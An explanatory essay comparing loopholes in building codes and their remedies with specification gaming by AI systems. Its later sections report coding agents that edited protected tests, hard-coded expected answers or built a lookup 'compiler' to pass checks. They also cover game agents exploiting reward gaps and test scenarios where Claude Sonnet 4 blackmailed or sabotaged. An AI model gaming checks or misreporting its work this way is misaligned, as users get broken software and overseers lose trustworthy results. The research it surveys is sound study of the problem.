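Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards differs from the one between prescriptive and performance-based rules. "Visibility must not fall below 10 metres" fixes a result, but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense because its content is settled in advance. Requiring a "low probability" of collapse is a standard because it leaves "low" to be defined later. The argument therefore supports answering common questions in advance, whether the answer concerns a feature or a result.

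Optimization affects which kind of rule works better because it saves designers more work than it saves officials. Software can test a thousand designs quickly, but an official still has to check whether the model of the winning design is accurate. Karpman and Rosenberg found that reviews of energy models took less than two hours in some places and more than 40 in others. Officials who spent longer on reviews had less confidence in the models, probably because they found more problems. Applicants can also keep using a loophole in a rule until someone amends the rule, whereas an official who applies a standard can reject the tactic the second time someone tries it.

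Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that performance-based rules suit cases where the regulator can readily assess the result, and that rules that fix the means suit industries whose members are similar enough for one solution to work for all. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese warns that the case for performance-based rules rests largely on theory, and that companies can respond to them as schools do when they teach to the test.

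Rules for steel frames, energy and fire meet the condition about assessment to different degrees. A regulator can eventually check predicted energy use against a meter, but has to trust predictions about collapse and fire. The whole-frame methods did fairly well once their factors were right, even for the designs that the search selected, at least in the simulations. The scatter in fire predictions suggests that a time-based escape rule would do worse if applicants could choose their own assumptions.

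A result-based rule also has to count everything that designers can give up in a trade. In the steel frames, the search moved material between members, and the check measured the effect on the strength of the whole frame. In the energy codes, designers traded insulation that lasts for generations for equipment that lasts for two decades, and the score treated the two as equal. If a regulator cannot accurately value such a trade, a prescriptive limit on the neglected part is safer than a more detailed simulation of the whole building.

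Prescriptive rules hold up best when the features they don't regulate cannot make the building much worse. Member checks protected frames that could redistribute their loads but added little protection for the others. Limits on energy components prevented very poor insulation but not bad combinations of permitted choices. A regulator who relies on prescriptive rules needs to test the worst combinations they allow, as Curtz and colleagues did.

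Even the steel-frame experiment relied on a prescriptive limit. The simulations could not detect local buckling in the thin parts of a beam, so Akchurin and colleagues excluded 121 of the 289 standard sections before the search began, leaving only those stocky enough to bend well past yielding. Without that limit, the algorithm could have chosen thinner sections that passed the whole-frame check only because the simulations left out this kind of failure.

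## How do building regulators close the gaps?

Code writers often use scope limits, which restrict a simple method to the buildings it suits and require a fuller analysis for the rest. New Zealand's fire recipe, for example, does not cover buildings with atriums. Akchurin and colleagues similarly excluded thin steel sections from their search, and ARCHER labels oversized parking bays MANUAL_CHECK so that a person reviews them.

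### Simple methods and unusual buildings

American engineers design for earthquakes with ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard on loads. Its simplest method, the equivalent lateral force procedure, represents the shaking as a steady sideways push at each floor. According to *Analysis Procedure Selection per ASCE 7-16 §12.6*, a help page from the software company ideCAD, the method assumes that mass and stiffness change gradually up the building and that the building hardly twists. A block of flats above an open shopfront breaks the first assumption, because most of the movement may occur in the flexible ground floor.

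The 2016 edition therefore had a table of permitted analysis methods. For buildings with the strictest earthquake requirements, engineers could use the simple method on a regular structure up to 160 feet tall. They generally could not use it on a building with a "soft storey", meaning one less than 70% as stiff as the storey above, and instead had to analyze the different ways the building could vibrate. *Removal of Modification to Table 12.6-1* (Neuman, 2024) reproduces Washington State's amended version of the table. Above 240 feet, that version allowed only a simulation of how the structure moves and is damaged during the shaking.

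The 2022 edition dropped the table. A federally funded project had simulated the collapse of irregular buildings designed by the simple method and by the vibration analysis. Bonneville and Yuan report in *The 2020 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* that the choice of method made no substantial difference to how the buildings performed. The official explanation, as Neuman summarizes it, was that the more rigorous methods were less consistent and no more accurate. The scope limit had taken up engineers' time without making the buildings noticeably safer.

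The same project did find that the rules poorly covered buildings that resist twisting mainly through walls or frames at right angles to the shaking, and the committee proposed new requirements for them. A scope limit helps only if the fuller analysis is better and the limit applies to the buildings that need it. Nobody had established either point for the old table by comparing collapses.

A designer can also stop just short of any threshold. A storey 71% as stiff as the one above differs very little from one at 69%, but only the second falls below the limit. FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020) also keeps some outright bans. In one category of building with strict earthquake requirements, no storey may have less than 65% of the strength of the storey above. An optimizer that saved money by weakening a storey would weaken it to exactly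 65%.

### Approving what the text forbids

The American model code lets officials approve designs that depart from its text. Under the 2015 wording in SBC Industry's *Alternative materials*, an official "shall" approve an alternative design that is satisfactory, complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. The comparison covers strength, fire resistance, durability and safety, among other things.

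This is a remedy for the high-ceilinged studio in the first section, where the walk to the exit was 40 feet longer than the code allowed but people had ten minutes to make it. An engineer could show the official how slowly the smoke would descend. If the evidence were weak, the official could require tests, which the applicant would normally pay for.

The clause lets officials accept good designs that break the rule, but it doesn't let them refuse bad designs that comply, such as the dangerously crowded call centre. The companion International Fire Code comes closer to allowing such refusals, because it lets a fire official set requirements for hazards the code doesn't cover.

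Code writers can also learn from approved alternatives what to put in the next edition. Shopping malls were an "alternative design" until 1982, according to Colorado Code Consulting's *Assessment of Alternate Materials and Methods of Construction* (2017), a set of training slides for officials. Officials had therefore seen real malls by the time they needed a rule for them.

The power to approve or reject alternative designs works only as well as officials can judge the evidence, and most of New Zealand's councils lacked that ability. The equivalence test is also weak because it only compares the new design with the prescribed one. If the prescribed wall leaks, a new wall that leaks no more than that passes. The official can reject it only under the separate condition that a design must meet the code's intent.

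### Who chooses the reviewer?

An authority without the necessary expertise can ask for a second engineer's opinion. FEMA's provisions require evidence of an independent review when a designer substitutes one kind of component for another in the system that resists earthquakes. A third party can do the review if the authority finds that party acceptable.

The developer usually pays for such a review, directly or through fees. Who chooses the reviewer probably matters more. In the fire example in the last section, a developer who consulted ten engineers about an unsafe design had an 82% chance of finding one who would accept it. Suppose the authority then picks one more engineer, who is just as fallible and works independently. That engineer wrongly accepts the design 16% of the time, so the overall chance of approval falls to:

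0.82 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13

If the developer could also shop among ten reviewers, the chance would be 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%. The review helps less if the reviewer starts from the first engineer's report or uses the same software, since both engineers may then make the same mistake.

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer comes from outside construction. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several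 things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the fee. Bias is also harder to catch in a structural review than in a pollution reading, because the review involves more judgment.

### Liability

Liability works after the fact, as Hammurabi's law did. A builder who may have to pay for a failure has a reason to care about defects that no rule mentions. The expected cost to the builder is:

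chance of failure × damage × chance the owner can still sue × chance the firm can still pay

Suppose a shortcut saves a builder £60,000 but has a 10% chance of causing £2 million of damage. The expected damage is £200,000, so the shortcut causes a net loss overall. But if only half of such defects are found within the time limit for claims, and only half of the firms are still solvent by then, the builder's expected cost is £50,000, which is £10,000 less than the shortcut saves.

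A legislature can lengthen the time limit for claims. In England, the Building Safety Act 2022 gave owners of unfit homes 30 years to bring certain claims over older work and 15 years for new work. In the example, if 90% of defects now surface in time, the builder's expected cost rises to £90,000. But fewer firms last that long, and if only 30% are still solvent, the expected cost drops back to £54,000 and the shortcut is profitable again.

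Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Act Raises Construction Biz Insolvency Risk* think the Act itself adds to the risk of insolvency for companies with thin margins, because it has made old liabilities harder to isolate. Compulsory insurance would keep money available for owners if a builder became insolvent, but good builders would share the cost of bad builders' work unless insurers could tell them apart.

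### Reading the meter

Australia has gone further than most countries in judging buildings by how they perform in use. The National Australian Built Environment Rating System (NABERS) rates an office's energy performance at up to six stars, based on twelve months of actual consumption and adjusted for factors such as climate and hours of use. Owners of large offices generally have to disclose a rating when they sell or let the space.

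Adjusting for hours of occupancy reduces the reward for having tenants who are rarely there. NABERS also offers a "base building" rating, which covers the services a landlord controls, such as lifts and central air conditioning, and leaves out the tenants' own lights and computers.

A new building has no meter readings to base a rating on, so a developer can sign a commitment agreement, a contract to design, build and run the building to a stated rating. An independent reviewer examines the energy simulation before construction. The developer can advertise the promised rating but has to obtain a measured rating after the building has been occupied for a year. If the engineer makes the simulation too optimistic, the developer may miss the promised rating, whereas under an ordinary energy code the simulation only has to satisfy the official.

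In Australia's 2019 construction code, one route to approval for offices includes a commitment to a 5.5-star energy rating. A simulation must show emissions no higher than 67% of the 5.5-star level, which leaves a margin for problems in use. It must also show comfortable conditions across 95% of the occupied floor area for 98% of operating hours, so a designer cannot save energy by letting occupants get cold. Officials still approve the building before its actual energy use is measured, and a later rating below 5.5 stars does not undo the approval.

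Average ratings have risen since the scheme began, but this is weak evidence that measurement caused the change, because equipment improved over the same period and owners of poor buildings have less reason to volunteer for a rating. Comparing offices just above and just below the size at which disclosure becomes compulsory would be more informative. Landlords could also exploit the boundary between their energy use and their tenants', for instance by moving some cooling onto the tenants' meters.

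The method is no use for fire or collapse, because almost every unsafe building would have a perfect record until the day it failed.

### How fast can a code change?

Regulators often close a gap by improving the rule, as when New York began to count tall mechanical floors or ASHRAE limited trade-offs involving a building's envelope. But more buildings can go up under the old rule before the new one takes effect. The International Code Council revises its model codes every three years, according to ICC's *Effective Use of the International Building Code*. Work on earthquake rules begins well before a model code adopts them. FEMA's 2020 recommendations, begun in 2015, fed into the 2022 edition of ASCE 7, which the 2024 model code adopted. In September 2024, Washington's engineers were still preparing the state's rules for the change. The process had taken at least nine years by then, though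 nobody was treating it as an emergency.

Suppose one building uses a new loophole in the first year, and the number of new buildings using it doubles each year as other developers copy the design. The total would be 7 buildings after three years and 511 after nine, though in practice growth would slow as developers ran out of suitable sites. An amendment that closes the loophole usually doesn't apply to existing buildings, so developers who hear that one is coming have a reason to hurry.

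Faster revision can also cause problems. Bonneville and Yuan describe engineers' frustration with earthquake maps whose values rose, fell, and rose again in successive editions. Each change had a scientific justification, but near a boundary between categories it could alter which structural systems a designer was allowed to use. A committee considered steadying the values by averaging them over several editions. It thought the idea was sound but dropped it because a new way of describing the shaking made averaging impractical at the time.

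Authorities can act faster when they have to. England's first major change after the Grenfell Tower fire took effect 18 months later.

### England's ban on combustible walls

Since December 2018, a prescriptive rule has required new outer walls on blocks of flats, hospitals and some other buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up to use materials from the top classes of the European fire classification, A1 or A2-s1,d0, with exceptions for parts such as seals and window frames. In 2022 the government also banned panels with the type of plastic core used at Grenfell from new outer walls on buildings of any height.

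Under the old requirement, people could argue about whether a wall "adequately" resisted the spread of fire. The ban leaves much less to argue about, but it also forbids some timber walls that an engineer might be able to show are safe. It applies only from 18 metres, so a developer who wants a cheaper wall can keep the building just below that height.

The ban covers materials but not how builders assemble them, so a wall of permitted panels can still have missing fire barriers behind it. It also does not guarantee that the panels on the building are the ones in the test report. It would not have corrected the problem with Arconic's certificate, because someone would still have had to compare the certificate with the panel.

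### The approval gateways

The Building Safety Act set up a national body, the Building Safety Regulator, to oversee "higher-risk" buildings, which are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. These projects go through three gateways, the first at the planning stage, the second before construction and the third before people move in. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) calls gateway 2 a "mandatory stop/go point". Since October 2023 the regulator has handled building control for these projects itself, so developers can no longer choose a private approver.

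For a long time, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) mostly held projects up. The legal target for a decision is 12 weeks for a new building and 8 for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to more time. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August 2026. The regulator set up a specialist Innovation Unit for new buildings in August 2025, and the unit's approval rate rose from 39% to 91%.

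In the 12 weeks to 29 March, the regulator approved 67% of the 284 applications it decided across all types of project (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data March 2026*, 2026). In the 12 weeks to 1 November, it approved 92% of 403 (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026). Approvals therefore almost doubled, from about 190 to about 371. But BCIS counts 1,687 applications still in process on 1 November. At the latest rate of decisions, the regulator would take about 50 weeks to clear them even if no more arrived.

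Some reports of progress were premature. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) says the Building Safety Regulator was approving more new homes than were entering the system. By the article's own figures, the regulator had approved only 9,499 homes, against 13,964 in new applications. The larger figure of 14,928 homes covered all decisions, including refusals. A refusal shortens the queue only until the developer applies again. The regulator had 178 new-build cases in progress on 1 June, up from 152 the previous October (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

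The delays have harmed safety as well as raised costs. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that approvals were taking 33 weeks in October 2026, longer than Specification Online's figure, perhaps because the two cover different kinds of work. The number of blocks being monitored for possible cladding repairs had risen by 12% since January, to 4,697, though part of that rise may be newly identified blocks. Residents can spend months behind dangerous cladding while the plan to remove it goes through an approval process meant to prevent such cladding. *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* (Simmons, 2026) adds that uncertainty over approvals prolongs repairs after insured damage, which increases the bills for temporary housing and lost rent.

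The UK government introduced a bill in October 2026 to speed up repairs to unsafe cladding, with criminal penalties for people who obstruct them, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. Lawyers in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain.

The higher approval rate is hard to interpret. Applicants may have learned to submit safer designs, or just better paperwork, which was still a problem in January. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator was trying to reduce the number of applications "lacking basic detail". The regulator may instead have become more lenient, since it had set itself a minimum approval rate of 65% for work on existing buildings and could meet that target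 by lowering its standards. An outside team could settle much of this by reviewing a sample of designs from before and after the rate rose, without knowing which were approved.

It is too early to judge from finished buildings whether the gateway system closes the gaps. According to Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*, the first new buildings are only now approaching the final gateway, which is expected to test how well organizations keep records.

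### The case against discretion

England's delays illustrate a general objection to letting officials decide whether a design serves a rule's purpose. A developer can check a 200-foot limit before buying the land, but nobody can be sure that a design "complies with the intent" until an official has ruled on it. By then the developer has paid for the drawings and may have had to borrow for longer while waiting.

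Two officials may give different answers about the same design, and local wording makes this more likely. The model code states that an official "shall" approve an equivalent alternative, but the City of Baltimore's *Section 102. Alternative Materials, Methods, and Insulating Systems* uses "may". On a plain reading, an applicant in Baltimore could prove equivalence and still be refused. This discretion lets an official favour a friend, or a firm that can afford more persuasive consultants.

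Some of these problems have partial remedies. A local code published by eCode360 requires an official who refuses an alternative to give the reasons in writing, so the applicant knows what to correct or appeal. If an authority also publishes its decisions, later applicants can see what it accepted, and code writers can turn a settled question into a rule, as they did with malls.

Literal rules are also less predictable than the objection assumes, and they treat developers less equally. Two New York courts read the definition of a zoning lot in opposite ways after the tower at 200 Amsterdam Avenue had gone up. Under energy codes with fixed scoring rules, developers who hire a modeller good at finding credits get better results than those who don't.

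Delay depends heavily on how many cases an authority sends for full review. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a year, and a routine check takes 5 hours and a full review 100. Reviewing every application in full would take 100,000 hours. If only 50 designs are unusual enough to need full review and the rest get routine checks, the total is 9,750 hours. England's gateway 2 covers many kinds of work on tall residential buildings, including internal refurbishment, which the Building Safety Regulator (2026) did not report as a separate category until its figures to June 2026. A lighter check for low-risk refurbishments would free reviewers for new towers, provided the rules correctly separated low-risk work from the rest, which the earthquake table shows is not easy.

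The objection about unpredictability is harder to answer for the first design of its kind, because there are no earlier decisions to consult. An authority can offer an opinion in principle before the developer pays for full drawings. But it must then either commit itself before seeing the details or keep the right to change its mind, which leaves the developer with much of the original risk.

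## How closely does this match specification gaming by AI systems?

People who train AI systems also write rules and then have to close the gaps in them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, most told by the researchers involved. Some surprises were welcome, such as new strategies in the board game Go. Many others were specification gaming, mainly because the score rewarded the wrong thing or the system's environment lacked a limit that the designers had taken for granted.

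In a benchmark based on the computer game StarCraft II, a team of AI agents fights a battle. The designers wanted the agents to learn to win, so they rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. But some enemies' shields regrow, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. Hong Kong's floor-area concession for bay windows had a similar weakness.

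A simulated game of hide-and-seek reasonably rewarded hiders for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. But the first version of the play area had no boundary, so the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. New York developers exploited a similar missing limit when they built mechanical voids.

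Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such behaviour is.

### How often do coding agents game their tests?

Coding agents, which write and edit software, usually work from a written request and a set of automated tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the request. For example, if the request was for a function that doubles a number, an altered test might require the answer 5 for an input of 2. Agents were told to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by violating their instructions.

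GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in which one expected answer in a large software project was wrong, and 54% of those in which two of the project's tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

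How often the models gamed the tests depended heavily on what they were told and allowed to do. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the software projects, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%, but letting it flag a task for a person lowered it to 9%. The same option cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the study is better evidence about what influences gaming than about how often current agents do it.

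Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that an agent could complete honestly. They set 30 programming projects, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. The measure of gaming was:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

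Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with project size. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent's program stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up, passing 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the lookup program scored higher on the visible tests.

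Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often the parts worked separately but not together, like New Zealand's cladding, which leaked where sound products met. An agent may write such a program because combining the features is hard. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on a database project fell from 35 points to 9, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler and barely changed on several other projects.

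Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 existing benchmarks with the help of an LLM judge. They report evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks on another, AutoLab. These figures cover only two of the 15 benchmarks. In one AutoLab task, an agent that had to construct an efficient sorting procedure submitted the best published one and received full marks. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether the task was to supply a good procedure or to show that the agent could work one out.

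### Could any imperfect score be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the real result worse. They compared policies, which are plans for how an agent behaves in every situation, and called a proxy "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom also leaves out a room, but it is unhackable, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers.

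That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it can either toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, or always clean the kitchen. The coin toss scores half a point on average, both on the proxy and by the owner's own scoring. Cleaning the kitchen scores nothing on the proxy but a full point by the owner's scoring. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner would prefer a clean kitchen.

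Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and policies compared by their average total reward.

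The result is more hopeful if the agent has only a finite list of policies, because an imperfect but unhackable proxy then nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring the policies to differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that tells them apart must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The paper also extends the negative result to agents that plan with a faulty model of the world, but finds no equivalent of the hopeful result for them.

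A proxy can count as hackable even if no one ever hacks it, because the definition covers every pair of policies on which the two rewards disagree, however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true reward below which an outcome counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but, in one result, applies it only to the optimized policy and a reference policy, which makes it much easier for a proxy to count as unhackable.

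The theorem about random policies mostly does not apply to building codes, since nobody submits a random mixture of buildings. If a designer chooses from a catalogue of steel sections, the list of possible designs is finite, so a safe proxy exists. But a regulator can know this without knowing how to find the proxy or whether it would be useful.

### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a score that omits some of what people care about. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They score the system only on the first two because these are easier to measure. Limited space and attention prevent all four from rising together, so the model caps the sum of their squares at 100.

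The stages in this table are invented, with zero as the lowest possible value for each attribute.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because the system uses spare capacity and makes some worthwhile trades, but then falls below its starting level. Someone who checked halfway would conclude that raising the score also raised the true value.

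Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. That minimum may be tolerable, so guaranteeing serious harm requires two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when gains in an attribute bring diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If both hold, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually makes people worse off than at the start, by as much as the minimum allows.

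Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what must happen under fairly specific conditions, whereas the one by Skalse and colleagues describes what could happen in almost any setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the optimizer is connected to human preferences only through the score. That assumption fits the StarCraft agents well but may fit an LLM poorly.

They also show that two changes can help. One is to stop the system from affecting the omitted attributes, as ASHRAE's limit on trade-offs partly does for insulation. The other is to let a person revise the score at regular intervals, which works in their model if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world too much between revisions. A three-year code cycle may be short enough for human developers but would be far too long for software that tests thousands of designs a day.

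### Matching the parts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, because both must turn goals into something that can guide another party's behaviour. The comparison also fits people who write building codes, except that a separate party checks compliance with the code.

| Building | AI system | Example: a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intent | A compiler that works on any program |
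| Text of the code | Specification | The written request |
| Checker | Grader | The automated tests |
| Builder or designer | Agent | The coding agent |

The map works well for coding agents. The fake compiler is in C (what the checker passes) but not in R (what the text permits), like the office with the long partition. Better tests would catch the fake compiler without any change to the request. A user might instead forget to ask for a safeguard that any sensible person would want. A program without that safeguard would be in R but not in G, like the crowded call centre, and would pass even perfect tests of the written request.

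The map fits the StarCraft agents less well because their score was both the specification and the grader. R and C were therefore the same set, and no written rule forbade the repeated attacks on shields.

A building code also sets a limit, whereas a reward is something to maximize. A developer usually gains nothing by exceeding the fire rules, but an agent rewarded for every extra point has reason to keep raising its score long after the score has stopped tracking the designers' intent. Tests fall somewhere in between, because an agent gains nothing more from them once they all pass.

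### Where the comparison fails

A builder who exploits a gap may later face a lawsuit, a failed inspection or a bad reputation. These threats don't always work, as New Zealand's insolvent building companies show, but an AI agent has no money or licence to lose. The company that trains or uses the agent can be held responsible, though. It often writes the specification too, and unlike a city dealing with a developer, it can retrain the agent.

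An architect may submit a handful of designs in a year, while an agent can make thousands of attempts. More attempts help an agent find both real solutions and false ones. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit with feedback, up to ten times, raised the average rate of gaming from 33% to 38% on software projects with contradictory tests, and raised honest success on the ordinary version of the tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests, and that the most severe cases often got worse.

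People usually discover a building's faults eventually, when the walls rot or a fire spreads. Bad software may crash within seconds, but if it gives a wrong answer that nobody can check, the error may never come to light. Software is much easier to test before use, however. A company can run a program thousands of times and keep the tests secret, whereas a council has to publish its rules so that people can obey them. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests cut successful gaming to near zero, although agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks.

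Some agents can also change their own grader, as those that edited the tests did. A developer can look for a lenient engineer but normally cannot rewrite the building code or the inspector's report, so ordinary building control has no close parallel to a coding agent's access to its tests.

### Does understanding the intent solve the problem?

The StarCraft agents had no information about why anyone would want to win a battle. An LLM can usually infer much of a request's purpose, and it may act on that purpose even where the text doesn't spell it out, as a conscientious builder might add a second door to the call centre. If so, specification gaming should decrease as AI systems improve.

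Such knowledge might have prevented a problem in fusion research. Researchers trained a system to control the hot plasma in an experimental reactor. Dharna and colleagues recount that it succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew to avoid this, but nobody had told the system. The researchers then retrained it without access to those coils.

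Some statistical evidence also supports this view. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the tests less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for coding agents, found that the rate fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models.

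Others expect the pressure to game specifications to persist. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that every grader reduces what people want to a simpler signal, so it may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, optimization favours it, and a more capable system will find more such opportunities. This plausibly explains many known cases, but they propose it as a hypothesis and do not test it directly.

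An agent that played NetHack, a dungeon game, gives this view some support. It had to find a character called the Oracle on one of the deeper levels, and researchers used an LLM's judgments of progress to encourage exploration. The game's score counted the agent as successful 40% of the time, but the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that caused hallucinations, which sometimes made a nearby creature look like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the LLM's guidance made the search more powerful. However, the LLM did not choose the agent's actions, so the case shows the effect of better search more clearly than the effect of better understanding.

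Zhong and colleagues' broader results also seem to contradict the optimistic view, because on software projects the more capable models generally gamed the tests more often. Neither this trend nor the one in Zhao and colleagues' study cleanly measures willingness to game a test, which may partly explain the apparent conflict. The gap in Zhao and colleagues' study comes mostly from programs whose parts do not work together, and better programmers write fewer of those. On the impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues counted gaming only if it succeeded, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would look honest.

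The 54% rate for GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding is enough. The instructions told it to follow the request over the tests, and to stop if the two conflicted. The rate dropped sharply when GPT-5 could flag the task for a person, which suggests that it could often recognize the conflict but tended to pass the tests anyway when it didn't have that option.

The falling rates may also overstate the improvement, because *EvilGenie* could not rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the worst gaps grow with project size makes this more plausible, since people give larger jobs to better agents. One way to separate the explanations would be to ask an agent, before it submits its work, whether that work does what the user wanted. An agent that wrongly answers yes may have misunderstood the request, but if it answers no and submits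 the work anyway, the problem is with what it is trying to achieve.

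## What do building codes suggest for writing AI specifications?

People who write instructions for AI systems need to make requests clear enough that an agent won't misunderstand them. They also need checks that the agent can't get around, because it may knowingly submit work the user did not want. Building regulators have had to deal with both problems, and AI specification writers can borrow at least seven of their methods.

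The evidence for these suggestions varies. A supported suggestion has had the expected effect in an experiment with AI systems. A plausible one has evidence from buildings, or indirect or mixed evidence from AI. An untested one has a reasonable argument for it but was not tested in any of the experiments described so far.

### "Make all tests pass"

Take an invented online shop whose software works out delivery charges from a published price list. Three of its 40 automated tests fail because parcels to islands come out too cheap. The owner tells a coding agent:

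> Make all tests pass.

The agent can do this by deleting the three tests, by changing their expected prices, or by adding code that recognizes the three test orders and returns the expected prices. None of these changes would make the code charge the next island customer correctly. All of them are in C, the set that the checker passes, and arguably in R, the set that the text permits.

### Adding the purpose

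The first rewrite states the purpose beside the rule:

> Customers should pay the delivery charge on the price list for every order. The tests are examples of this rule. Make them pass by correcting the calculation.

The shortcuts now clearly break the instruction, so they are no longer in R, but they remain in C because the checker still only runs the tests.

Lawyers call such a statement a purpose clause. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends including one in any rule that relies on a proxy. One of its examples is a 1992 US law on home copying of digital music. Legislators expected digital tape recorders to dominate, and their definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did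 not cover the device, although the judges accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law. A Senate report had described the law's aim of preventing repeated digital copying, but even a purpose clause in the law itself might not have helped, because the definition excluded hard drives so plainly.

The article reports little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses. New Zealand's rule on damp walls came close to stating its purpose, but walls built under it still leaked because officials had no good way to tell whether a design met it.

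AI developers can test the value of reasons more directly, by training the same model with and without them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic. Their tests put an AI in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The researchers then compared three kinds of training data:

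- About 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%.
- Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%, or about 1% with more data.
- Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice matched the best of these results with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

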